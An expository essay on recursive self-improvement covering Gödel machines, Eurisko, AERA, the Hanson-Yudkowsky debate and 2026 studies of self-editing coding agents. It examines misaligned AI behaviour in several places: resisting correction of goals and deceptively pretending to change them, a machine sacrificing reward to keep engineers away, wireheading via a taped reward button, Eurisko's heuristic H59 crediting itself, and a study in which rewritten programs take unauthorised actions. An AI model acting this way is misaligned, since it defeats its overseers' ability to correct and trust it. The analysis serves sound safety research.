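By 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, as a platform for a Gödel machine, and had described several ways to implement the proof search. They published another chapter on the subject in 2012. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same collection, Wang and Goertzel summarised their chapter as a "formal model" that is optimal under certain assumptions.

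The virtual machine was part of Sleight, the programming system that Steunebrink described to Muehlhauser in 2013. A compiler translates programs written in Scheme into Sleight's own code. A running program can read and change all of its variables, its own code, and the list of routines waiting to finish. It can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

Sleight also had to avoid an infinite regress. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. To let a program inspect and change its interpreter, a second interpreter can run the first, a third can run the second, and so on, forming what is called a reflective tower. Steunebrink objected that a tower with no top has no well-founded description of how the whole machine behaves. A Gödel machine needs such a description for its axioms. Sleight therefore uses a single interpreter with a stack of saved states,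 which Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". It has the same effect as moving up and down the tower.

The Gödel machine itself was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited resources. He reported no proof of a target theorem and no rewrite based on one. The project had dealt with self-inspection but had not tested the proof search, which takes most of the computation.

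Steunebrink was not optimistic about programming a Gödel machine, starting it and waiting for results. He thought people might have to teach, test and correct an AI as it grew, much as they do with children. He was "hedging" his bets by also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program.

### What better provers change

In 2006 Schmidhuber addressed the question of whether theorem proving was too hard for computers, since the programs of the time needed human help with anything difficult. He replied that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already relied heavily on automated search. The AI provers of 2025 and 2026 are a much better answer, because they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and can write proofs that a computer checks line by line.

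These provers lower the bound $f/P(w)$ by giving the right proof technique $w$ a much higher probability. If there are 20 equally likely instructions, a proof technique 100 instructions long is one of about $10^{130}$ programs of that length. If a language model instead gives each correct instruction a probability of 0.9, the whole program has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. The Gödel machine can use such a model because its six proof instructions keep invalid steps out of the proof wherever the suggestions come from, and the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher.

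A better searcher also makes it harder to justify a rewrite that ends the search, because the machine gives up more by stopping and has to prove limits on what a very large neural network might discover. Rewrites that leave the searcher alone avoid most of this problem. A good candidate is replacing a routine with one that provably gives the same outputs in fewer steps. Such a proof is mostly about code, so it resembles the mathematics that AI provers do well.

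The value of most other rewrites depends on how the world will respond. The axioms used to prove a target theorem therefore have to be true of the world, whereas a mathematician can choose axioms and prove what follows from them. For example, no prover can derive from arithmetic that pulling a lever earns 1 point.

Even true axioms may be too weak to prove anything useful. Suppose they specify only that the machine's surroundings follow some computable probability distribution. Among the distributions that match everything the machine has seen so far, one gives no reward after a rewrite, and another gives no reward unless the machine makes the rewrite. A proof has to hold for every distribution the axioms allow, so the machine can't prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

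Programmers can avoid this by giving some environments more weight than others. For the robot that searches for petrol, Schmidhuber suggests the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments whose behaviour takes a lot of computation to produce. The robot can then discount many strange environments without ruling them out. But the weights are an assumption about the world, and if they are badly wrong, a better prover will only find the wrong rewrites sooner.

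## The intelligence a seed AI needs before it can start

A seed AI must already have some intelligence before it can start, because it improves itself by understanding what its parts are for. A Gödel machine can begin without understanding its own code, because a blind search finds any available proof given enough time.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI. Until the parts work together as a mind, the programmers can use only what each part does separately. He thought that getting them to work together would be a heroic feat, and that the AI would still be very weak at first. He therefore expected the programmers to dominate the early stages of development. Without significant intelligence, he argued, the AI would never be more than an optimising compiler.

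Such a compiler can't get past its limits by optimizing its own code, as Yudkowsky explained in a 2008 blog debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler that uses the same optimizations, so a second run usually finds nothing new. A compiler that normally runs out of time might find a little more on each run. Yudkowsky imagined a first gain of 20%, with each later gain a fifth of the one before. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

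Yudkowsky proposed getting around the limit by building a complete but very simple mind, with every necessary part present in a crude form and designed to fit the others. Evolution, by contrast, produced very complex brains long before general intelligence. Once the simple mind had any intelligence at all, the programmers could use it to help build the next improvement. He did not specify how much intelligence would be enough. Douglas Lenat had already used his program Eurisko to test how far a program could get with very little intelligence.

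### How Eurisko edited its own heuristics

Lenat wrote Eurisko to overcome a weakness in AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts. AM used heuristics to decide which concepts to modify and which results to keep. But it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, as Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Eurisko was meant to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts.

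In Eurisko, as Lenat describes it in *EURISKO* (1983), every concept is a record with named slots. A heuristic has slots for the conditions under which it applies, slots for its actions, and a slot for its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics have the same format as other concepts, so a heuristic that edits concepts can also edit heuristics. One series of edits went as follows:

1. Eurisko had often used a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had succeeded many times, so Eurisko gave itself the task of generalising H12.
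2. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, and several conditions had to hold together. Eurisko replaced "and" with "or", so that one condition was enough.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of them only some of the time, recorded the results, and permanently kept this one and a variant of another.

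The failed rewrite made Eurisko better at choosing later rewrites, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, whose rules filled over 100 pages, and supplied a plausible fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided its next alterations. It simulated some 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

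The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. After four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour.

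Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who checked its work after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win*, argues that 40% is probably too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software.

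The tournament also doesn't show whether editing its heuristics helped Eurisko, because simulating thousands of battles might have been enough. Lenat's simulation of biological evolution is better evidence. The simulated animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided them. Eurisko could learn, for instance, that an animal that became worse at fighting should also become better at sensing predators. Lenat gave no figures for this comparison.

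### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat designed Eurisko so that it could improve its own control code, the part that chose what to work on and which heuristics to run, but its edits always caused bugs. He blamed the program's poor mastery of programming and its poor models of learning. Eurisko lacked the understanding it needed to rewrite its own code, which is an example of Yudkowsky's circularity.

Smaller edits sometimes worked. The programming language Lisp has a slow test, EQUAL, for whether two structures have the same contents, and a fast one, EQ, for whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL and replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

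Lenat's main explanation was the length of the code. AM at first defined each concept in a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to a short definition often produced another useful concept. For example, AM could turn a test for sets of sets into a test for lists of lists by replacing one word. As it continued, its definitions grew to half a page, and similar changes mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics were even harder to edit, because each consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions.

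Lenat spent years dividing these blocks among more specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits then succeeded much more often, because each slot held code with a known purpose and format. Eurisko could change the code sensibly without working out what it was for, since Lenat had done most of that work when he designed the slots.

But new heuristics kept requiring new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics. Eurisko sometimes invented these itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. None of the 11 heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was working on.

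Eurisko also had trouble judging its own heuristics. One of the first it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any of Eurisko's code, they could also have edited any safeguard against this. Lenat eventually prevented them from editing a small part of the code, much as the success-story algorithm kept its comparison rule fixed.

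AM's early results had suggested that much more would follow, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared, as Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems*. Yudkowsky attributed this to Eurisko's lack of insight, meaning knowledge, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Eurisko's edits came from random changes or simple rules, and each success led to too few others. This fits Lenat's account, since the slots supplied some of the insight Eurisko lacked, and Eurisko could seldom create good slots for itself.

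### AERA and growth within limits

AERA, which Bas Steunebrink worked on alongside his Gödel machine, started from a small program and was meant to grow by learning. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he explains that he had doubts about relying on proofs because designers can't describe the world in all its complexity or foresee every environment an AI will encounter. Relying on a proof that the AI will succeed in a controlled environment therefore means putting too much faith in what its designers anticipated.

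*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Nivel, Thórisson and 11 others, including Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, describes AERA. AERA follows a vast number of lines of reasoning in parallel and gives priority to those it predicts will be most valuable. It builds models from its experience, and these become more useful as they accumulate. It is meant to keep improving after it leaves the laboratory, within limits its designers set on what it may do.

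In the main demonstration, a prototype observed people and learned to take part in real-time conversation that used other channels of communication as well as words. AERA could therefore learn a complicated skill without programmers writing out the rules or the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need.

But AERA could learn to converse without getting better at learning. In Yudkowsky's terms, it may have improved its content while the improver stayed much the same. A stronger test would compare how quickly AERA learns an unfamiliar task before and after it has learned to converse. Deleting the conversation models in some runs would help show whether they caused any improvement. AERA's designers also had to supply the learning method, so the system began with their understanding of how to learn.

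### Hanson's objection about many small insights

In the 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a few deep insights could start rapid self-improvement. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

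Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. The team's tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have changed this. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He accepted that some insights help with a very wide range of problems, but he expected these to be rare. If he is right, an AI with a good theory of its own design could be in Engelbart's position, with the right general idea but without most of the details.

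Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the process, the human brain, almost unchanged. A computer might make someone 10% better at certain problems, but people still had to do most of the designing of the next computer. Each improvement therefore led to a smaller one, as with the compiler. Yudkowsky suggested that things might have gone differently if every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point. A self-improving AI would change the part that has the insights.

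Hanson thought 10% was far too low for modern computers. He also asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive, since people can use each new thing they learn to change to improve other things. Yudkowsky answered that the gains that matter are those that help people make still better tools, and that most office work doesn't help them do so.

The reply explains why an AI that rewrites itself could gain more than Engelbart's team did, but not how many insights it would need. Yudkowsky later asked how much of the AI problem consists of large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. If it is mostly detail, even an AI better than its programmers will have to find thousands of small improvements. It might still find them quickly by running many copies of itself, which Engelbart could not do.

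Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the lesson of Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and had started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, but Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He pointed out that if knowledge matters more than architecture, an AI has less to gain from redesigning its architecture.

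Hanson also expected that AIs could use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead acquired broad knowledge of the world by training on enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Lenat seems to have been right that an AI needs to know a great deal, but people did not have to enter it all by hand.

### Predicting which edits will help

Language models largely satisfy Yudkowsky's precondition, because they have considerable general intelligence before they start to improve themselves. The highest level in his 2002 list was infrahuman AI, and he suggested testing for it by whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind on the other end. Current models can do far more than hold such a conversation. But Yudkowsky expected an AI's intelligence to come from code designed by its programmers. A coding agent has some such code, called its scaffold, which includes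 its instructions and the loop that calls the model and runs tests. Most of the agent's ability, though, comes from the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

An agent can read its scaffold like any other program, so this is where insight into its own code should be easiest. In October 2026, Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested whether a program can predict the value of a scaffold edit before running it. The original scaffold told a model to write a solution to a programming problem, ran some tests on it, and let the model retry once. The search for a better scaffold had three parts:

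1. The model proposed 96 edits. The researchers tested each edited scaffold four times on the same 16 problems.
2. They fitted a formula that predicts an edited scaffold's success rate from nine numbers. One was the success rate of the scaffold before the edit. The other eight were a compressed numerical summary of the edit's text.
3. In each of 24 rounds, the model proposed eight edits. The search ran only the one with the highest prediction and kept the four best scaffolds for further editing.

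The formula simply multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$\hat{v} = w_0 R_{par} + w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_8 e_8 + b$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the predicted success rate, $R_{par}$ is the success rate before the edit, and $e_1$ to $e_8$ summarise the edit. The fitting procedure chooses the weights and the constant $b$ that minimise the squared errors on the 96 trial edits.

The researchers compared this with a formula that uses only the earlier success rate, and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing which scaffold to edit next from past test results. Each search had the same total number of test runs. Twelve searches with each method gave these average success rates, in per cent, on problems the searches had not used:

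| Scaffold | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 57.4 |
| Best of the 96 trial edits | 82.8 | 85.1 | 24.2 | 60.6 |
| Chosen by earlier success rate only | 84.2 | 85.3 | 23.0 | 60.4 |
| Chosen by the Huxley-Gödel method | 85.1 | 86.5 | 25.7 | 64.0 |
| Chosen with the edit's text as well | 87.0 | 86.6 | 28.4 | 65.2 |

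Using the text of the edit gave the highest average in every column, but some of the differences are too small to be reliable. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it scored 2.8 points higher than using the earlier success rate alone, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.0. It led the Huxley-Gödel method by 1.9 points, but the interval, from -0.9 to 4.7, includes zero.

The predicted rankings matched the measured ones only weakly. On trial edits left out of the fitting, the correlation between the two was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The predictions also required a lot of testing. On Polyglot, the 96 trial edits took 6,144 of the 9,280 test runs, about two thirds.

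So the text of an edit contains some information about whether the edit will help. But the formula captured patterns in 96 measured examples and included no representation of what any line was for. This is closer to Eurisko's rules for guiding mutations than to the insight Yudkowsky had in mind. The experiment also used two older models and did not ask either to predict the results of its own edits, so it can't show how well a current model understands its scaffold.

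### Understanding weights

An agent can usually find out what a line of its scaffold does by reading it. A weight has no name or comment to explain its purpose, and it works together with an enormous number of other weights. An AI can still learn which data and training methods tend to produce better models, and so improve its successors' weights without understanding them, as a plant breeder can learn which crosses produce better wheat without knowing what each gene does.

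Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that lasting self-improvement may also require introspection, the ability to simulate one's own operation and work out what a change would do. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar threshold and need introspection to cross it.

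For a language model on its own, this would mean being able to change its weights and the process that runs them, and having an adequate description of both, though not necessarily a full copy. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a review of experiments that current models have only "quasi-introspection". For example, models can monitor their own reasoning to some extent, but when they revise their own answers, they stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold, relies on benchmarks that people designed.

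The threshold is a hypothesis based on an analogy. There is no single measure of a language model's complexity, so nobody can say how close current models are to the threshold. How close they are also depends on what counts as the system. A model may be unable to inspect its own weights while it runs, but a larger system that includes the model, the training code and the stored weights can retrain those weights and test the result. Evolution improved brains without introspection, so its absence does not prove that self-improvement must stop.

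How well an AI understands itself limits the kind of self-improvement it can make. On Yudkowsky's scale of understanding, coding agents have reached the third epoch in understanding their own scaffolds, because they can connect a measure such as speed or success rate with a particular piece of code, then invent and test a replacement. The fourth epoch requires an AI to trace its idea of intelligence down to its source code and stored data. In a language model, the stored data include the weights, and no AI has yet been shown to trace that idea to more than a small part of its weights.

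## Whether the goals survive the rewriting

A program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite its goals, as the thermostat in the first section did when it changed its target. A guarantee against such failures could cover three things. Suppose the thermostat earns a point for every hour its sensor reads 73 degrees.

| What the guarantee covers | How the thermostat can fail without it |
|---|---|
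| The goal as written is kept | A rewrite changes 73 to 60, and the thermostat lets the room cool |
| The goal as written is what the designers meant | The thermostat warms the sensor and leaves the room cold |
| The system's model of the world is true | The thermostat relies on a boiler that is broken |

A system can have any one of these guarantees without the others. A Gödel machine guarantees only that it will keep its goal as written, with some exceptions.

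### How a Gödel machine may change its utility function

Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function, and even its target theorem, if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. In the simplest case, the machine replaces the formula without changing the goal. If evaluating the utility function takes 100 steps, and another formula always gives the same answer in 10, the replacement rates higher under the old function because it saves time.

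The machine may also give up its aim altogether. In the lever example, it could earn 890 points by switching to the lever. Suppose someone offers it 950 points to adopt a new utility function that will make it ignore the lever for the rest of its life. By the old function, 950 is better than 890, so the machine should accept if it can prove that the offer is genuine and that waiting would not bring a better one. It would refuse an offer of 800 points. Once it adopts the new function, it judges further rewrites only by that function.

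The machine is therefore guaranteed to change its utility function only when the change is an improvement as measured by the current function. This is still a strong condition, because that measurement also includes the effects of any later goal changes that the new function would lead to.

The designers may have meant something other than the goal they wrote down. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input is 11. Suppose the designers connect this input to a button that a person presses when she is pleased with the machine's work. The axiom refers only to the digits, so if taping the button down would produce more 11s, the machine can correctly prove that it should do so. It may then delete its proof searcher and most of its other software, as it could in the lever example, because the taped button will keep producing 11s without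 further computation.

Schmidhuber mentions such deletions only for "uninteresting" environments, where repeating one action earns the most reward. But the utility function partly determines whether an environment is uninteresting in this sense, and a carelessly chosen one can make a rich world uninteresting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose fixed aim is reward from a button that its users press when the AI pleases them. It might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

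### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems, not only those that use proofs, will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent compares possible futures by its present goals. If those goals change, its future self will work towards something else, which will usually serve the present goals less well. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

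Yudkowsky had made the same argument in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. He considered an AI with three goals whose programmers want to remove one. The AI stops them because its future self would then pursue all three goals instead of two, which is better by its present goals.

Both writers allowed exceptions. In Yudkowsky's, an AI that wants to grow learns that its programmers will destroy it unless it changes its goals. Changing them may then serve its present goals better than being destroyed would, although pretending to change might serve them better still. The offer of 950 points is the same kind of exception.

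The argument also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, examined these assumptions formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They distinguished three kinds of agent by how each values self-modifying actions.

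Suppose a thermostat has ten hours left to run and is expected to keep the room comfortable for eight of them. A rewrite would give it a new scoring formula that awards a point every hour regardless of temperature. It would then get full points without heating the room, so it would stop heating, and the room would stay comfortable for only one more hour.

| Agent | How it values the rewrite | Points with the rewrite | Points without it |
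|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the formula it will have afterwards | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | By its present formula, assuming that its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present formula, taking the change in behaviour into account | 1 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite, and the ignorant agent may make it by accident because it sees no difference. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic in this sense. By "harmless" they meant that the agent does as well by its original utility function as it would without the ability.

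A Gödel machine is a realistic agent, because both sides of its target theorem use the present utility function and include whatever the new program would go on to do. But the theorem about realistic agents applies only to those that always choose the best action. An agent that tries to keep its goals can still lose them if it misjudges the effects of a rewrite.

### A careless goal that the machine cannot repair

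Goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. In a mailing-list discussion of the Gödel machine with Yudkowsky in October 2004, the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that the axioms might contain mistakes that the AI would be unable to fix. For example, someone might define the utility function carelessly, and Dai did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI.

Yudkowsky replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell". Because the field generally overlooked the problem, he thought it hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for leaving it out unless Schmidhuber planned to build the machine. He also questioned whether a Friendly AI had to use a utility function.

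The taped button shows why the machine would not accept a repair. Suppose the machine has 890 steps left and earns 3 points at each, or 2,670 in total. Its engineers notice the tape and write a new utility function that rewards good work. The machine would then remove the tape and earn an honest press on one step in ten, which is worth 267 points by the old function. The machine can't prove that the repair is an improvement, because by its current standard the repair loses 2,403 points. By that standard, it would even do better to give up 2,000 points to keep the engineers away.

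More observation would not help the machine correct a mistaken utility function. It can record its engineers' complaints as facts and use them in proofs, but none of its axioms connects a complaint with a mistake in that function. It can therefore learn that the engineers want a different goal without having any reason to adopt it.

### Goals as approximations to what the programmers meant

*Creating Friendly AI* had already proposed a way to give the AI such a reason. The AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about what it should be trying to do, so it could discover they were wrong. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. He illustrated it with an AI that is told by its programmer to love its "mommy and daddy" and concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

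If the instruction is the AI's final goal, it refuses any correction, because a correction would mean fewer copies. If its final goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, it plans to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. A better AI treats his words as evidence of what a sane programmer would want. It accepts his correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. An even better AI remembers that it has misunderstood goals before and checks with him before acting.

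The difference lies in what the AI takes its goal to be:

| What the AI tries to achieve | Result |
|---|---|
| Whatever is stored under the label "Friendliness" | It can store an easier goal there |
| The description stored there now | It resists tampering, but also correction |
| The thing in the world that the description approximates | It resists tampering and accepts correction |

The goal of the thermostat that changed its own target belongs in the top row, and a Gödel machine's utility function belongs in the middle row.

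An AI with a goal of the kind in the bottom row can learn about it from its programmers. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and estimates how the programmers would react in each:

| | They approve | They object | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

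If the programmers approve, only the worlds in that column remain possible, and the probability that the action is Friendly rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If they object, it falls to 9/9,009, or 0.1%. If they say nothing, it rises slightly, to 95.24%, because the programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to stay correctable. Suppose it can't tell whether Friendliness means X or Y. If it asks its programmers, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and if it doesn't, 50%. Asking is better whichever answer is true, so the AI needs no separate rule to obey them. Most of the time the uncertainty makes no difference, because it affects all options equally. It matters when an action would cut the AI off from further information, for example by locking the programmers out.

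The programmers can also make mistakes when they build the AI. To correct these, Yudkowsky proposed a second mechanism, causal validity semantics, in which the AI looks at where its goals and code came from. Suppose an AI sets out to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r". Normally it deletes the "q", because the letter was not part of its plan. Similarly, the AI would regard itself as the result of its programmers' intentions. It would treat a typing error, a bug, a bit flipped by radiation or a badly designed goal system as interference between the intention and the result, and would rewrite itself as the programmers should have written it. If they came to regret causal validity semantics itself, the AI should ideally be able to replace that too.

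### What could go wrong with a correctable goal

Yudkowsky acknowledged several weaknesses in this design, one of which is that a program can merely imitate it. A programmer could attach a number to each goal, call it a probability, and let certain signals raise or lower it. The program would then behave exactly like one with goals of adjustable strength, but its real goal might be the signals, the same fault as in the machine with the taped button. Yudkowsky gave no test for telling the two kinds of program apart.

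Another weakness is circular trust. A young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they have told it so. But unreliable programmers would make the same claim, so the claim can't remove any doubts the AI has for other reasons. Putting the belief in the source code doesn't help either, because the AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. Yudkowsky thought this limit would apply to any sufficiently intelligent AI, however its programmers designed its goals.

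The search for valid causes also has no natural end. Yudkowsky based it on the rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The AI's goals get their validity from its programmers, who got theirs from human nature, which came from evolution. Evolution started with chemicals that had no intentions, so by this rule nothing that followed is valid, including the rule itself. Yudkowsky thought the AI could stop applying the rule before the rule invalidated every reason to apply it, but he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

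Instead of a proof, he relied on what he called renormalization, in which the AI judges each part of its philosophy against the whole. An arbitrary goal that slipped in would conflict with many other principles, and the AI would remove it. This could correct isolated errors, but not an error that affected most of the principles at once. He also conceded that if the AI lost its philosophy completely, it could not rebuild it from a record of what its programmers had said. He hoped that the AI would then have no preferences left and would shut down in an orderly way, provided its programmers had prepared it to.

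An AI could also start rewriting itself before it can tell which of its goals are mistakes. To work out what its programmers meant, it needs to understand the principles by which people choose between moral views, which takes a lot of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this understanding might still be "basically useless" when rapid self-improvement first became possible.

### From interpretation to proof

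*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* already shows more concern with stability. Yudkowsky's list of what it would take to wipe out humanity includes a system that modifies itself probabilistically and does not keep a fixed target, such as directed evolution.

Two years later, Yudkowsky looked to formal proof for a remedy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) responds to the objection that a powerful AI could rewrite its source code to escape any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to change its goals need not want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. This is the same argument as Omohundro's, and it does not rule out an AI changing its goals by mistake.

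Yudkowsky compared the AI's position with that of engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors. They can't correct the chip after they have made it, so they prove in advance that the design is right. They divide the work as follows:

1. An engineer chooses the next intermediate statement to prove. This keeps the search from growing exponentially.
2. A complex program finds a formal proof of that statement.
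3. A simple program checks every step.

The engineer may choose badly and the complex program may have bugs, but neither can get a false step past the checker, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do all three jobs when it rewrites itself, inventing designs as a person does and checking them as a machine does. This might keep its goals stable through many rewrites. The AI needs a far more reliable check than its own judgement because, over a long series, even rare errors of judgement are likely to let a bad rewrite through.

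The suggestion brings the two designs closer together, since the AI would use its understanding to propose the rewrite and a proof to justify accepting it. Yudkowsky did not develop it in detail and referred readers to Schmidhuber's 2003 report for a related idea. AI provers can now supply many of the intermediate statements that engineers had to choose in 2006.

The comparison works less well for the goals themselves, because an engineer can check a multiplier circuit against an exact definition of multiplication, but nobody has an exact definition of what the programmers of a Friendly AI mean. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its builders think, from philosophical failure, in which they have tried to build the wrong thing. A proof can rule out many technical failures, but it can't show that the definition it starts from is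 right.

### Safety failures that persist through rewriting

Nobody has built an AI with either kind of safeguard, but coding agents allow a narrower test of whether a program that breaks a safety rule after one rewrite keeps breaking it after later ones. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked language models to rewrite small programs repeatedly, usually to make them more efficient. The programs carried out actions that needed permission, such as writing a file or using a tool on someone's behalf.

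In each generation, a model wrote two new versions of the program, and a selection rule decided which version would run next. A separate log recorded every action, so a program could not hide a violation. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete all permitted work, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The researchers set the rules and tests, and no program could rewrite them. The experiments therefore tested whether a recognisable failure persists, but they did not test whether an agent would change its own goals.

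One set of programs used tokens, which are records that grant permission. A full check of a token cost 12 units, and looking up its version number cost 1. A model could save money by storing the result of a full check and repeating the check only when the version number changed. Programs that did this passed all the original tests. After four generations, the researchers made some tokens depend on permissions granted elsewhere. Withdrawing one of those permissions cancelled the token but didn't change its version number, so the cheaper programs went on acting without permission.

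The original program remained correct because it made a full check every time. The rewrite relied on a stored answer instead of checking the world, much as an AI does when it treats its description of Friendliness as the definition. A proof would not have prevented this error if its axioms wrongly implied that every cancellation changes the version number.

The 72 runs were split equally among three models and covered two kinds of rule change. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The models soon repaired the unsafe programs when they kept editing the current program and the new tests determined which version ran.

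The failures persisted when the system chose programs from an archive by their old test scores. The researchers varied whether the new tests applied to the program the model edited, the program that ran, or both.

| Programs that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe after ten generations | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one the model edited | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one that ran | 0 | 72 |
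| Both | 0 | 72 |

When the system used old scores to choose which program to run, it chose an unsafe one 132 times. In 123 of those cases, a newly written version that passed the tests was available.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and selection code inside another system for evolving programs. In 22 of 48 runs, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place for 100 rounds of editing, although every archive contained a correct one. In a matched comparison over 60 rounds, updating the scores made all 48 selected programs correct on the researchers' main tests. New combinations of events still exposed 3 unsafe programs, compared with 25 under the old scores.

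A failure can also last when the tests are up to date. Many systems keep the current program if every new version fails, even if the current program has failed too. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. In 14 of these 84 attempts, both new versions failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe. Going back would not help a seed AI with carelessly written goals, because its original version would be wrong too.

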